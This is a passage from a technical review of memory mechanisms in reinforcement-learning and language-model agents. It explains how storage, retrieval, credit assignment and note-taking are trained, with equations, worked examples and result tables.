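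In the example, the first pass could mark B as one step from the goal, because the slot for B to C ends there. In the second, the slot for A to B could read that result and mark A as two steps away. This resembles value iteration, a standard planning method that spreads values outward from a goal one step at a time:

$$d(s) = 1 + \min_{s'} d(s')$$

Here $d(s)$ is the distance from state $s$ to the goal, and the minimum is over the states the agent can reach in one step. Nobody programmed the network to compute this. But when Ritter and colleagues froze a trained network and trained decoders to predict distances from its slots, each extra pass let the decoders predict correctly for states farther from the goal. The improvement continued up to six passes, although the agent had trained with only four.

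The first test was the Memory&Planning Game, a 4-by-4 grid of symbols in which the agent sees only the symbol under it and the symbol it has to reach. The layout changes with each episode, and within an episode the agent gets one goal after another. Earlier agents did about as well as a strategy that explores perfectly but forgets everything when the goal changes. The Episodic Planning Network took the shortest path after only a few goals.

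In One-Shot StreetLearn, which uses photographs from Google Street View, the agent has 200 steps to reach as many goals as it can in an unfamiliar neighbourhood with five intersections. It sees each goal only as an image. The Episodic Planning Network reached 28.7 goals per episode, while MERLIN and the Memory Recall Agent reached at most 14.5 and an LSTM reached 10.0. In the last third of each episode, after most of the exploration, the network did 88% as well as a planner with a perfect map. Its performance dropped only slightly in neighbourhoods with seven or nine intersections.

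These figures come from the best run of a large search over settings. The test area was the south-east of Paris, and the other three quarters of the city were in the training set, although Ritter and colleagues describe the test area as a held-out city. The agent had not seen these neighbourhoods before, but it had trained on similar streets.

The method also requires a lot of computation. With 200 slots, one pass takes 40,000 comparisons, and the agent makes several passes before every action. In a version that needs less computation, only the 50 most recent of 100 slots exchange information, after reading from the full memory. This version kept 92% of the full method's performance on the Memory&Planning Game.

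HCAM reached 26.8 goals on StreetLearn without any module designed for planning, compared with 19.9 for the gated Transformer-XL. Lampinen and colleagues attribute HCAM's success to storing sequences. On this task, its chunks were only four steps long, and it read 32 of them at a time, which covered about half of an episode. The transformer also did better than MERLIN even though it stored single moments, so reading from memory in several layers probably accounts for part of the gain.

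An agent may be able to do some of its planning before it knows the goal. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) gave a three-layer transformer a record of random exploration in a new grid and asked it for the best action from a given square. In over 60% of tests, it took shortcuts that were absent from the record, compared with 2% for random choice. Their analysis indicates that the network stores intermediate results alongside the experiences as it reads them, then uses those results to choose an action. However, they trained it on correct actions, which is much easier than learning from reward.

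### Long context or a small state in place of slots

Recent studies have asked whether an agent needs a separate store at all. One alternative is a longer transformer context. Another is a state-space model, a recurrent network with an update simple enough to compute efficiently over long sequences. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) gives the basic form:

$$h_k = A h_{k-1} + B x_k, \qquad y_k = C h_k$$

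The learned matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ control what the state $h_k$ keeps, what it takes in from the input $x_k$, and what it passes on.

*RLBenchNet* (Smirnov and Gu, 2025) compared networks with roughly equal numbers of parameters. On a grid-world memory task where the agent sees only 3 by 3 squares, the LSTM, the gated recurrent unit and the original Mamba, a state-space model, learned nothing useful. Mamba-2 and both versions of Transformer-XL succeeded. Mamba-2 scored highest and needed an eighth of the memory Transformer-XL used, but it struggled to land a simulated spacecraft without velocity readings, a task on which the transformers did well.

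A fixed-size state seems weaker when an agent has to retrieve something exactly. *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (2025) reports a test in which the agent sees a colour, collects apples for 750 steps, and must then choose the matching colour. A transformer with the whole episode in its context did better than DeltaNet, a network with a fixed-size state. Adding a 64-step attention window to DeltaNet closed most of the gap, though results varied a lot between the three runs. When the task was looking up facts in text, DeltaNet with a window of the same size averaged only 19.8%, compared with 44.7% for the transformer. Widening the window to 1,024 tokens raised DeltaNet's score to 40.4%.

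An agent that keeps everything in context may have to work with a longer history than it saw in training. In *Memo*, Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find a series of objects in simulated houses. Their agent, Memo, replaces each stretch of about 256 steps with 32 learned summary vectors and keeps all the summaries. Its success rate was 7.5% higher than that of a transformer with the full history, and it used an eighth as many vectors. Both agents improved for about 10,000 steps, roughly two and a half times the training length, and then got worse. Memo did much worse when it was trained with stretches of exactly 256 steps instead of stretches that varied in length by up to 20%.

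In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) kept only four summary vectors, which their agent rewrites every 32 steps. They trained agents with four kinds of memory on tasks of 500 steps, then let them continue for 4,000. In one task, the agent repeatedly looks for the same hidden key and door in a dark room, and in the other it repeatedly visits three goals in a maze.

| Memory | Size after 4,000 steps | Doors in a 500-step task | Doors, last 500 of 4,000 steps | Maze goals, last 500 of 4,000 steps |
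|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten summary | 250 KB | 29.1 | 46.0 | 26.6 |
| Gated recurrent unit | 3 KB | 29.6 | 40.6 | 19.1 |
| Full history | 24.6 MB | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| All summaries (Memo) | 3.2 MB | 29.6 | 10.6 | 1.8 |

At the training length, the four memories performed almost equally on the door task, but past that length the two that grow fell far behind. Wiping the memory at each new attempt prevented Memo's decline in the maze but not the full-history transformer's, so an excess of old records can't fully explain the transformer's decline.

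Gupta and colleagues had found the opposite, with Memo about 5% more successful than a version that kept a fixed number of summaries. The difference may come from how much the agent has to remember. The houses in Gupta and colleagues' tests contain about 30 objects each, while Wang and colleagues' dark room has one key and one door. In the dark room, one summary vector worked as well as sixteen. Those results show that a small memory can retain information for a long time, but the task hardly tests how much it can hold.

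The same limitation applies to *ELMUR*, which gives each layer of a transformer its own external slots. The agent chose correctly every time in corridors of up to a million steps, far beyond its attention window, but it had only one cue to remember, as in the corridor with the coloured panel.

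## How the memory's contents and keys are trained

A query can only retrieve what the agent recorded. In the corridor, nothing at step 10 tells the agent that the panel's colour will matter, and the first evidence that it does comes about 500 steps later, when the agent opens a door. Agents trained only by reward, such as the RL-MEM agent of Wayne and colleagues, learn by the policy gradient:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t R_t\, g_t$$

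Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, including those of the encoder and the write layer, $\eta$ is a small step size, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the action at step $t$. The update makes actions followed by high returns more likely. With a truncation window of 20 steps, the encoding at step 10 gets a training signal only from actions up to about step 30. The agent is only walking during those steps, so the encoder learns to record what helps with walking.

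A longer window helped RL-MEM on only some tasks, so it is not a reliable solution. MERLIN worked with a 1.3-second window, even on a six-minute task, because it trains its stored vectors on a different signal.

### Training the contents by prediction

MERLIN's predictor learns from every observation, so it does not have to wait for a reward. Its forecast of the next state variable, $z_t$, is called the prior, a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a spread for each number in $z_t$. Correcting those means and spreads with the new observation gives the posterior, from which MERLIN draws the $z_t$ that it writes to memory. Apart from the weights on its parts, the loss at each step is

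$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p(o_t, R_t \mid z_t) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the prior and $q_t$ the posterior. To keep the first term low, decoder networks must reconstruct all the agent's inputs, including its last reward, from $z_t$, and must also predict the return $R_t$. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior is from the prior. It is small when the forecast was good, so it trains the predictor to make use of its memory. It also discourages the network from putting unexpected information into $z_t$ unless that information improves the reconstruction enough to be worth the cost.

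Suppose the corridor's panel covers 10 by 10 pixels of the image and is equally likely to be pure red or pure green. If $z_{10}$ leaves out the colour, the decoder's best guess is 0.5 for each of the panel's 200 red and green values. Each guess adds 0.69 to the reconstruction loss, or 139 in total. Encoding the colour removes that loss and can add as little as 0.69 to the divergence. Training therefore strongly favours a predictor that records the colour at step 10, long before the agent reaches the doors.

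The incentive to record a detail depends on how much of the image it fills, whether or not it is useful. A 40-by-40-pixel poster that was randomly red or green would affect the loss sixteen times as much as the panel, even if it had nothing to do with reward. A network with limited capacity might record the poster and miss a small cue that the task depends on.

Wayne and colleagues added return prediction to make the state variables emphasise information relevant to reward. They varied its weight from 0.1 to 1,000. Performance changed little over a broad middle range but fell sharply at both ends. The state variables became insensitive to reward when the weight was too low and to everything else when it was too high. The best-performing agent did not have the most accurate image predictions.

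Return prediction helps less when the delay is long. At MERLIN's usual discount of 0.96, a reward 500 steps away counts for about a billionth of its size. Return prediction therefore provides almost no training signal for recording the colour at the panel, so the signal has to come from image reconstruction.

Wayne and colleagues also tested MERLIN with parts removed. It did much worse without its external memory, without return prediction, or when its predictor was trained only to predict returns. The last version also had no learned prior or divergence term, so the comparison does not show whether forecasting or reconstruction matters more.

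In MERLIN's standard design, the policy can read the memory, but a block on its gradients stops the policy loss from changing the predictor. Reward therefore influences the stored vectors only through reward reconstruction and return prediction. Wayne and colleagues included the block to test whether an agent can store useful memories without gradients from later decisions, and MERLIN's success shows that it can. Removing the block made no clear difference to performance.

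*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) describes a simpler agent, the Reconstructive Memory Agent. It keeps MERLIN's decoders and value prediction but has no prior and no divergence term, which helps to separate the effects of forecasting from those of reconstruction. Hung and colleagues tested it on Passive Visual Match, a task much like the corridor. The agent faces a coloured square for five seconds, collects apples in another room for 30 seconds, and must then choose the same colour from four.

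The Reconstructive Memory Agent learned this task in roughly the same number of episodes for any delay from zero to 60 seconds. An agent with the same kind of memory but no reconstruction did worse once there was a delay. Truncation can't explain the difference because gradients covered the whole episode for both agents. Reconstruction evidently helps even when the reward signal can reach the memory write and the task does not require forecasting. HCAM needs its reconstruction loss for the further reason that Lampinen and colleagues stop all gradients from entering its memory, so later rewards can't train the encoder through what the agent stored.

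### Training the keys but leaving old states alone

An agent can also learn from its reads without changing what it stored. Full backpropagation through a memory would follow each read back to the moment of writing, then to whatever the agent had read at that moment, and so on. Faulkner and colleagues considered this too expensive and put a stop-gradient, written SG, into the key of the Memory Recall Agent:

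$$k_i \leftarrow W_k[\mathrm{SG}(p_i), \mathrm{SG}(v_i)] + b_k$$

The stop-gradient leaves the values of the stored image embedding $p_i$ and the stored LSTM state $v_i$ unchanged but makes the training algorithm treat them as constants. A wrong choice at the doors can therefore change the key weights $W_k$ and $b_k$, but it can't change the image network or the LSTM through the old record.

For example, suppose a slot holds two numbers, 1 for colour and 5 for wall texture, and the key weights are 0.2 and 0.6. The key is then $0.2 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 5 = 3.2$. If the loss falls by 1 for each unit the key rises, the gradients for the two weights are −1 and −5, so training raises both weights. The gradients for the stored numbers would be −0.2 and −0.6, but the stop-gradient discards them.

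In what Faulkner and colleagues call jumpy backpropagation, the learning signal jumps from the read to the key and skips the steps in between. Removing it hurt performance on five of their 13 tasks and made little difference on the other eight. This method can teach the agent to search by colour only if the encoder has already stored the colour in the slot.

Cutting gradients through memory sometimes does little harm. *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?* (2026) studied policies trained by differentiating through a physics simulator, and cut these gradients while keeping the memory itself. The cut did almost no harm when the policy received its exact velocity. Gradients through memory improved learning only when velocity was noisy or hidden, so the policy had to infer its current motion from the past. Many systems still truncate these gradients. For example, in *Physical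 Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026), a robot policy carries its memory from one training segment to the next but stops the gradients at the boundary.

### Contrastive prediction and reconstruction

Since later reads can't improve the Memory Recall Agent's stored contents, Faulkner and colleagues used an auxiliary loss called contrastive predictive coding. The LSTM state $h_t$ has to pick out the image embedding from $k$ steps later among other embeddings from the same stretch of experience. The main part of the loss is

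$$-\log \frac{\exp(x_{t+k}^\top U_k h_t)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j^\top U_k h_t)}$$

where $x_{t+k}$ is the correct embedding, the sum runs over all the candidates, and $U_k$ is a learned matrix for each distance $k$. If there are four candidates and $h_t$ gives them all the same score, the correct one has a probability of 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. If the correct one scores 2 and the others 0, its probability rises to 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34.

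The agent usually makes such predictions for up to 10 or 50 steps ahead. To predict well, the agent needs $h_t$, which it also stores in its slots, to contain information about where it is and what it is about to see. This loss requires $h_t$ to encode only what distinguishes one moment from another, whereas reconstruction requires every pixel. This can be a weakness, because all the candidates come from the same stretch. The loss therefore gives the agent no reason to encode a feature that stays the same throughout, such as the colour of the walls.

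Faulkner and colleagues compared this with a reconstruction loss, in which decoders rebuild the current image, the last action and the last reward from $h_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{REC}} = c_{\mathrm{image}} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} + c_{\mathrm{action}} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{action}} + c_{\mathrm{reward}} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reward}}$$

Contrastive prediction worked better on tasks that involve spotting a difference between two rooms, while reconstruction worked better on most navigation tasks. A plausible reason is that navigation depends on the layout of the whole scene.

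Reconstruction can also greatly reduce performance. In What Then Where, the agent sees a digit and must later recall where that digit appeared among four. An LSTM with slots scored 26.2, but adding reconstruction reduced the score to 3.0, well below the score of about 12.5 expected from guessing among the four positions on all 50 trials. Faulkner and colleagues did not tune the reconstruction loss, so a different weight on the image might have prevented the drop.

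### Passing reward back along reads

If the panel were in a side room, the agent would have to go and look at it, and better encoding would not teach it to do that. Hung and colleagues make a similar point about Sparse Attentive Backtracking, which sends gradients from a memory read back into old recurrent states. These gradients improve what the network represents but do not train the earlier choice of action.

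Hung and colleagues studied this problem with Active Visual Match, a version of Passive Visual Match in which the agent first has to find the coloured square in a two-room maze. The right choice at the end earns 10 points and a wrong one earns 1. Between the search and the choice, the agent collects about 36 apples worth five points each. The number of apples varies, giving the apple reward a standard deviation of about 25 points, which hides the few points gained by finding the square.

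Again, gradients covered the whole episode. The difficulty comes from the ratio of signal to noise in the policy gradient for the first phase, which without discounting is approximately

$$\mathrm{SNR} \approx \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}[\text{apple reward}] \cdot C(\theta) + \mathrm{Var}[\Delta\theta \mid \text{no apples}]}$$

where $C(\theta)$ does not depend on reward. Discounting removes the apple noise but also the final reward, since at 0.96 per step almost nothing remains of it after 30 seconds. When the apples were worth nothing, the Reconstructive Memory Agent learned to look for the square, provided its discount was close to 1. With apples worth one point it learned slowly, and with five-point apples it failed.

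Hung and colleagues' solution, Temporal Value Transport, uses the agent's own reads to decide which earlier moments deserve credit. After an episode, the algorithm looks for reads with a sharpness $\beta$ of at least 2, and takes the sharpest read in each such stretch. It ignores reads that focus mainly on the last $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 25 steps at $\gamma = 0.96$. For each remaining read, at step $t'$, it changes the reward of every step $t$ more than 25 steps earlier:

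$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\, w_{t'}[t]\, \hat{V}_{t'+1}$$

Here $w_{t'}[t]$ is the weight the read gives to the record from step $t$, and $\alpha$ is 0.9. $\hat{V}_{t'+1}$ is the agent's estimate of future reward one step after the read, the first estimate that can take the retrieved information into account. The agent then trains on the changed rewards in the usual way.

Suppose the panel is in a side room off the corridor. The agent turns towards it at step 8 and sees it at steps 10 and 11. At step 510, the agent is at the doors and reads from memory. After the read, it expects a reward of 8.

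| Record | Read weight | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step 10, panel | 0.70 | 5.04 |
| Step 11, panel | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Step 300, blank wall | 0.15 | 1.08 |
| Step 500, near the doors | 0.05 | 0 |

With the discount of 0.96, the added rewards raise the return for turning at step 8 by about 5.3. Without them, a reward of 10 at step 515 would contribute only about 0.00000001 to that return. Step 500 gets no added reward because it is too recent. The blank wall at step 300 gets an added reward of 1.08, so the agent also becomes more likely to repeat whatever it happened to do there.

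Hung and colleagues added Temporal Value Transport to the Reconstructive Memory Agent and tested it on tasks in which an early action is rewarded only later.

| Task | What the agent must do early | With value transport | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Visual Match | Find a coloured square | Solved the task | Little better than guessing |
| Key-to-Door | Pick up a key | Learned to take the key | Did not take it reliably |
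| Key-to-Door-to-Match | Take a key, then open a door to see a square | Solved the task | Chance at the final choice |
| Latent Information Acquisition | Touch three objects to learn which are good | Usually touched all three | Touched about one |

In Key-to-Door, the agent should walk to the door whether or not it has the key, so it does not need memory to choose its actions there. It reads from memory anyway, because whether it took the key affects how much reward it should expect. That read is enough to send value back to the moment it picked up the key. When the apple reward varied little, even an LSTM without slots or value transport learned to take the key. The slots therefore helped mainly with credit assignment in this task.

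The method works only if the agent first succeeds by chance and learns to make the right read. In Active Visual Match, the sharpness of the strongest read reached the threshold before the agent chose correctly with any reliability, and the agent's behaviour early in the episode improved only after the threshold was reached. In the journal version of the paper, Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) report that the mechanism was never triggered in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires a long sequence of correct actions before the first reward.

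Value transport slightly reduced performance on a task that requires remembering images but not long-range credit assignment, presumably because some reads sent value to irrelevant moments. Hung and colleagues apply a small penalty to sharp reads to discourage this.

Human demonstrations can supply links between decisions and the past moments they rely on, which an agent would otherwise have to discover. *Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations* (2024) trains a transformer with these links, called memory dependency pairs, and reports that they help with long-term credit assignment. Better memory alone may not be enough, since *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers improved long-term memory but not long-range credit assignment.

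### Credit for what language-model agents write

Some language-model agents keep their memories as written notes and learn by reinforcement when to add or change a note. The reward often comes much later, when the agent answers a question using the notes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, lists these delays as an open problem and concludes that they far exceed what current methods can handle.

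*Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026) explains why a single reward at the end is a weak signal for training individual memory operations. Suppose an agent performs $K$ memory operations, each with an independent effect of equal variance on the final score. Every operation receives the same reward, but each causes only $1/K$ of the variation in that reward. With 100 operations, 99% of the variation is noise when judging any one of them. The proposed method deletes a note, has the agent answer again, and checks whether the answer changes.

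Deleting one note at a time can miss duplicates. If two notes contain the same door code, the agent still answers correctly without either one, so both seem worthless. *MemCredit* (2026) therefore measures the credit of a memory $m$ relative to a particular set $S$ of other memories:

$$\Delta(S) = V(S \cup \{m\}) - V(S)$$

If a correct answer is worth 1, each note gets a credit of 0 when $S$ contains the other note and 1 when $S$ is empty. *MemCredit* tries many sets $S$. Temporal Value Transport would divide the credit between the two notes according to their read weights, which avoids the dependence on $S$ but does not test whether either note made a difference.

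*Mem-T* (2026) also passes credit from later retrievals back to the writing of a note, but it gives the agent's retrieval record a weight of only 0.1. Its other signal is based on which passage contained the evidence for the answer. It therefore depends less on the agent's reads than Temporal Value Transport does, but someone has to identify the evidence.

An agent can also answer wrongly because it wrote a poor note or failed to find a good one. *Uni-Mem* (2026) penalises a failed retrieval only if the stored notes could have supported a correct answer, and otherwise attributes the failure to the writing. Under the same rule, a wrong choice at the corridor's doors would be attributed to the query if some slot contained the panel's colour, and to the encoder if none did.

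## Agents that decide when to store and when to retrieve

RL-MEM, MERLIN and the Memory Recall Agent write a record and search their memory at every step, even when there is nothing worth recording or recalling. An agent can instead treat storing, discarding and retrieving as actions and learn when to take them from reward, as it learns to move. In the corridor, an agent that stored only its view of the panel would need one slot and would have to read it only once, at the doors. But the agent then has more decisions to learn from reward, which may arrive long after it makes them.

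### Choosing where an observation goes

Kim, Cochez and colleagues (2023), in *A Machine with Short-Term, Episodic, and Semantic Memory Systems*, used Q-learning to train an agent to make storage decisions. Its environment, the Room, simulates 64 people who move their belongings among 28 places. A person has a probability of one half of putting an object where such things usually go, such as a bowl in a cupboard. At each of 128 steps, the agent observes the location of one person's object and then answers a question about an object it has seen. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer earns 0.

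An observation is a record with four parts, such as (Bob's laptop, AtLocation, desk, 42), where 42 is the time step. It enters a short-term store with a single slot, and the agent then chooses one of three actions:

- forget the record
- move it to the episodic store, which keeps it unchanged
- move it to the semantic store, which drops the owner's name and replaces the time with a count, as in (laptop, AtLocation, desk, 3)

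The state for Q-learning is the full contents of the short-term, episodic and semantic stores, $s = (M_o, M_e, M_s)$. A network with a separate LSTM for each store estimates the value of each of the three actions. Training largely follows DQN, with a discount factor of 0.65.

The agent learns what to store, but fixed rules determine what it overwrites and retrieves. The episodic store overwrites its oldest record, and the semantic store overwrites the record with the lowest count. To answer a question about an object, the agent uses its most recent episodic record of that object. If it has none, it uses the semantic record with the highest count for that kind of object.

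The table gives the average number of correct answers out of 128. Agents with both stores had to divide their capacity equally between them.

| Storage policy | 8 records | 16 records | 32 records | 64 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always episodic | 35.0 | 56.8 | 90.6 | 128.0 |
| Always semantic | 61.6 | 84.2 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Random, both stores | 39.4 | 54.6 | 76.0 | 82.6 |
| Trained, stores empty at first | 60.4 | 85.3 | 109.1 | 117.9 |
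| Trained, semantic store prefilled | 59.2 | 86.8 | 116.5 | 123.8 |

With 32 records, the trained agent clearly did better than agents with only one store. An agent that chose between the two stores at random scored only 76.0, so having two stores was not enough. The trained agent had learned to put unusual observations, such as Frank's train at the circus, in the episodic store and typical ones in the semantic store.

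With a memory of 8 or 16 records, always using the semantic store worked about as well as the trained agent. With 64, the episodic store alone gave perfect answers, probably because it could hold the latest sighting of all 64 people. The trained agent had only 32 episodic slots, so it could not have done the same. Learning what to store helped only when the memory was too small to hold everything but large enough to hold many exceptions.

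The prefilled agent started with common-sense facts from ConceptNet, a public database. It discarded typical observations and never added to its semantic store. This was sensible because Kim and colleagues had also used ConceptNet to decide where the simulated people usually put things.

The low discount limits what the agent can learn, because a reward ten steps later counts for only 1.3% of its size. This is good enough in the Room, where every step has a question and a record that is likely to help soon is also likely to help later. In the corridor, storing the panel brings no reward for 500 steps, so this agent would have practically no incentive to learn to store it.

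### Deciding when to search

Neural Episodic Control searches its stores before every action. In *Agentic Episodic Control*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that this does harm when rewards are rare, because most of the stored returns are close to zero and are little help in choosing an action. Their agent consults its store only in certain states. They tested it on BabyAI-Text, a set of grid worlds described in words, where the agent is given instructions such as to pick up a grey box.

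Each record contains a key, the best action so far and the return that followed it:

$$(z(s),\; a^*,\; \hat{Q}(s, a^*))$$

To make the key, the language model Qwen2.5-32B reduces the observation to a few facts: the direction of the target, whether the agent is carrying something and which neighbouring squares are blocked. A fixed text encoder then turns this description into the vector $z(s)$. The agent changes an existing record only when it gets a higher return, so it has the same weakness as the maximum rule in random environments.

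The same language model acts as a recogniser of critical states, those in which the choice of action makes a large difference to the return. Yang and colleagues define the difference as

$$\Delta(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

but the agent never computes it. The prompt instead asks the language model whether the description gives a direction to the target. If it does, the agent finds the one record whose key has the highest cosine similarity and repeats its action. Otherwise the language model picks an action with the help of a map of the rooms explored so far. The retrieval decision is therefore closer to a handwritten rule than to a learned action. Reward updates the records but trains neither the recogniser nor any other network.

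After 70,000 steps of experience, the agent succeeded 95% of the time on UnlockLocal, where it has to fetch a key and open a door. GLAM, which fine-tunes a language model by reinforcement learning, succeeded 1% of the time. On GoToLocal, where the agent only has to walk to an object, GLAM had the higher success rate, 91% compared with 84%.

When Yang and colleagues made the agent retrieve from the same store at every step, the agent did worse on all three tasks they tried, especially UnlockLocal. They attribute this to interference from irrelevant records. But retrieving at every step also stops the language model from choosing actions when the target is out of sight, which could explain part of the drop.

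With keys made from the raw text, success fell from 83% to 49% on GoToLocal and from 52% to 30% on PickupLocal. The language model's descriptions are useful partly because the prompt specifies exactly the facts needed to choose the next move in these grid worlds, so a new kind of task would probably need a new prompt.

Computer use is a harder setting for a retrieval gate because the agent sees a long series of screenshots, most of them unimportant. *MementoGUI* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model that clicks and types frozen and adds a separate vision-language model to control its memory. For each screenshot, the controller produces an importance score $o_t$, a short summary, a box around the relevant part of the screen and a yes-or-no retrieval signal. If $o_t$ exceeds a threshold, the controller adds the summary and the cropped image to a store for the current episode.

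At the end of an episode, the controller summarizes what happened in a single record, which includes the outcome, the main actions and a few image crops, and adds it to a cross-episode store. It searches this store at the first step of a new episode, and after that only when the retrieval signal is on. The search finds past episodes with similar goals and screenshots, and a trained selector then removes the irrelevant ones.

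The controller learns all this from labelled recordings of computer use and, for two of its four parts, from pairs of better and worse outputs. Its training doesn't use task reward, so it doesn't have to learn across the long delay between a storage decision and its consequences. But the controller can learn only what was labelled important, which may not be what helps the frozen model act.

On GUI-Odyssey, a test of phone tasks that involve several apps, the frozen model UI-Venus-1.5-8B chose the recorded action 54.6% of the time with no history. A list of all its earlier predicted actions raised this to 66.3%, the within-episode store raised it to 67.7%, and the two stores together raised it to 68.3%. Most of the improvement came from having any history at all. Success on whole tasks rose from 1.3% to only 3.6%.

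Without the selector, adding the past episode that looked most similar lowered the match with recorded actions to 64.4%, no better than adding a random episode. With another frozen model, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, adding the most similar episode was better than adding a random one but no better than adding none.

Zeng and colleagues also built MementoGUI-Bench, a test of 80 recorded computer tasks in which the right action often depends on an earlier selection or instruction. A language model grades the agent's actions, its progress and the consistency of its memory. With both stores, UI-Venus's progress score rose from 2.00 to 5.16, but its score for matching the recorded action fell from 1.80 to 1.67. The consistency score is less informative, because every model without a history gets zero. The agent's mistakes also don't affect what it sees next, because the screenshots come from a recording.

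### Ranking records by usefulness

A record can resemble the current task and still be useless, as the failed attempt to add similar episodes in MementoGUI shows. *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each record a utility that rises or falls with the results of using it. Each record is a triplet $(z_i, e_i, Q_i)$ consisting of an embedding of the task, a written summary of an attempt at it, and the utility.

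For a new task, the agent first finds the 5 or 10 most similar records above a similarity threshold. It then ranks these by

$$\text{score}_i = (1-\lambda)\,\widehat{\text{sim}}_i + \lambda\,\hat{Q}_i, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

where the hats mean that the agent expresses each quantity in standard deviations from its average. Suppose one record has a similarity one standard deviation above average and a utility one below. Another has average similarity and a utility one standard deviation above average. They score 0 and 0.5, so the less similar record wins. The language model receives the best 3 or 5 records as part of its prompt. If no record passes the threshold, it works without any.

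The language model stays frozen, but after the attempt the agent moves the utility of each record it used towards the reward by 30% of the difference between them. Neural Episodic Control applies the same kind of update to its stored values. A new record starts at 0. If it then contributes to three successes with a reward of 1, its utility rises to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66, and a subsequent failure with a reward of −1 lowers it to 0.16.

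All the records in the prompt get the same reward, even if the model used only one of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest dividing the credit more precisely. Each record also has only one utility value, so a record that is excellent for one task and harmful for a similar one gets an intermediate value.

The MemRL agent went through five sets of tasks ten times each. On the last pass it solved an average of 77.2%, compared with 73.6% for MemP and 63.1% for the same models without memory. MemP stores procedures from past attempts but does not learn their utility. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, MemRL reached 94.9% and MemP 88.5%. Zhang and colleagues also varied the weighting of similarity and utility, and found that an equal mixture did better than pure similarity ($\lambda = 0$) or pure utility ($\lambda = 1$).

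These scores come from tasks the agent had already attempted, so it could succeed by remembering the solution. That seems to have happened on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from many fields. Its success rate there rose from 35.7% without memory to 57.0%, but the agent did just as well when it could use only feedback from earlier attempts at the same question. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to memorisation.

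Tasks held back from the learning phase are a better test of whether the records generalise. Averaged over four sets of such tasks, MemRL solved 79.4%, MemP 76.6% and the models without memory 70.9%. On ALFWorld, MemRL solved 97.9% and ordinary similarity search 95.0%, a difference of only four tasks out of 140.

### Training a model to keep notes

Better record selection does not make a frozen language model better at taking notes. In *MemPO*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead train the model's weights and use no external store. At each step, the model rewrites a summary of what it has found so far. At the next step, it works from the question and the previous step, including that summary. The summary is a kind of recurrent state written in words, and anything it leaves out is soon lost.

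Reinforcement learning rewards the model for a correct final answer. To tell it which summaries were good, Li and colleagues add a reward at each step:

$$R^M_t = P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{summary}_t) - P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{history before } t)$$

The model's own probabilities measure how much of the necessary information the summary preserves. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 with the full history and 0.5 with the summary, the reward is −0.1. A summary that drops distracting material can earn a positive reward. The training algorithm compares rewards across attempts at the same question and reinforces the better summaries. This solves much of the delay problem, but only for tasks with a known correct answer.

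In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) let the model keep notes in ordinary files. Their Coding Agent Memory Gym has four environments: shopping, repairing software, doing research with a search engine and developing machine-learning models. The agent can create, search and edit files with shell commands, and the files last until the episode ends. When the environment replaces the text in the model's context, the agent must save its current state in a short continuation file. Other notes are optional.

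A record can therefore be any text the agent writes, and retrieval is whatever command it uses to find or open a file. Training rewards task success and adjusts the probability of every token the model produces, including those in its notes. The trained agent, using the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, succeeded on 54.4% of test tasks. CompactionRL, which trains a model of the same size to compress its context, reached 48.0%. AgeMem, which gives the model six special memory tools, reached 25.3%.

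Luo and colleagues think files work better than special tools because the model has already seen many file commands in its training on code. Before any training in the Gym, the model assigned higher probability to file commands than to AgeMem's tool calls. During training, AgeMem tried its memory tools in only 53 of 261,941 responses, which gave it little chance to learn their value from reward.

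The agent with files learned to use them more. The share of episodes in which it chose to store something, retrieve it and use it rose from 8.0% in the first quarter of training to 20.9% in the last. These figures exclude the compulsory continuation file, which was apparently enough in most episodes.

### Gains from memory and gains from the model

A comparison between two memory systems means little if they use different language models. The next table keeps the acting model the same in each row and gives the closest available comparison.

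| System | Test | Comparison | Comparison's score | System's score | What learning changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Episodic Control | PickupLocal, success | Tree of Thoughts prompting | 25% | 45% | Store only |
| MemRL, with GPT-4o-mini | New ALFWorld tasks, success | No memory | 31.4% | 45.7% | Store only |
| MementoGUI | GUI-Odyssey, actions matched | List of past actions | 66.3% | 68.3% | Controller network, then store |
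| MemPO | Ten questions at once, F1 score | Trained without memory | 11.0 | 24.2 | Language model |
| Coding Agent Memory Gym | Four environments, success | Same files, no training | 17.4% | 54.4% | Language model |

MemRL gives the clearest evidence that a store can help by itself, because it keeps the language model frozen and tests it on new tasks. The choice of model matters more, however. On the same ALFWorld tasks, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-mini raises the success rate from 31.4% to 83.6% without any memory.

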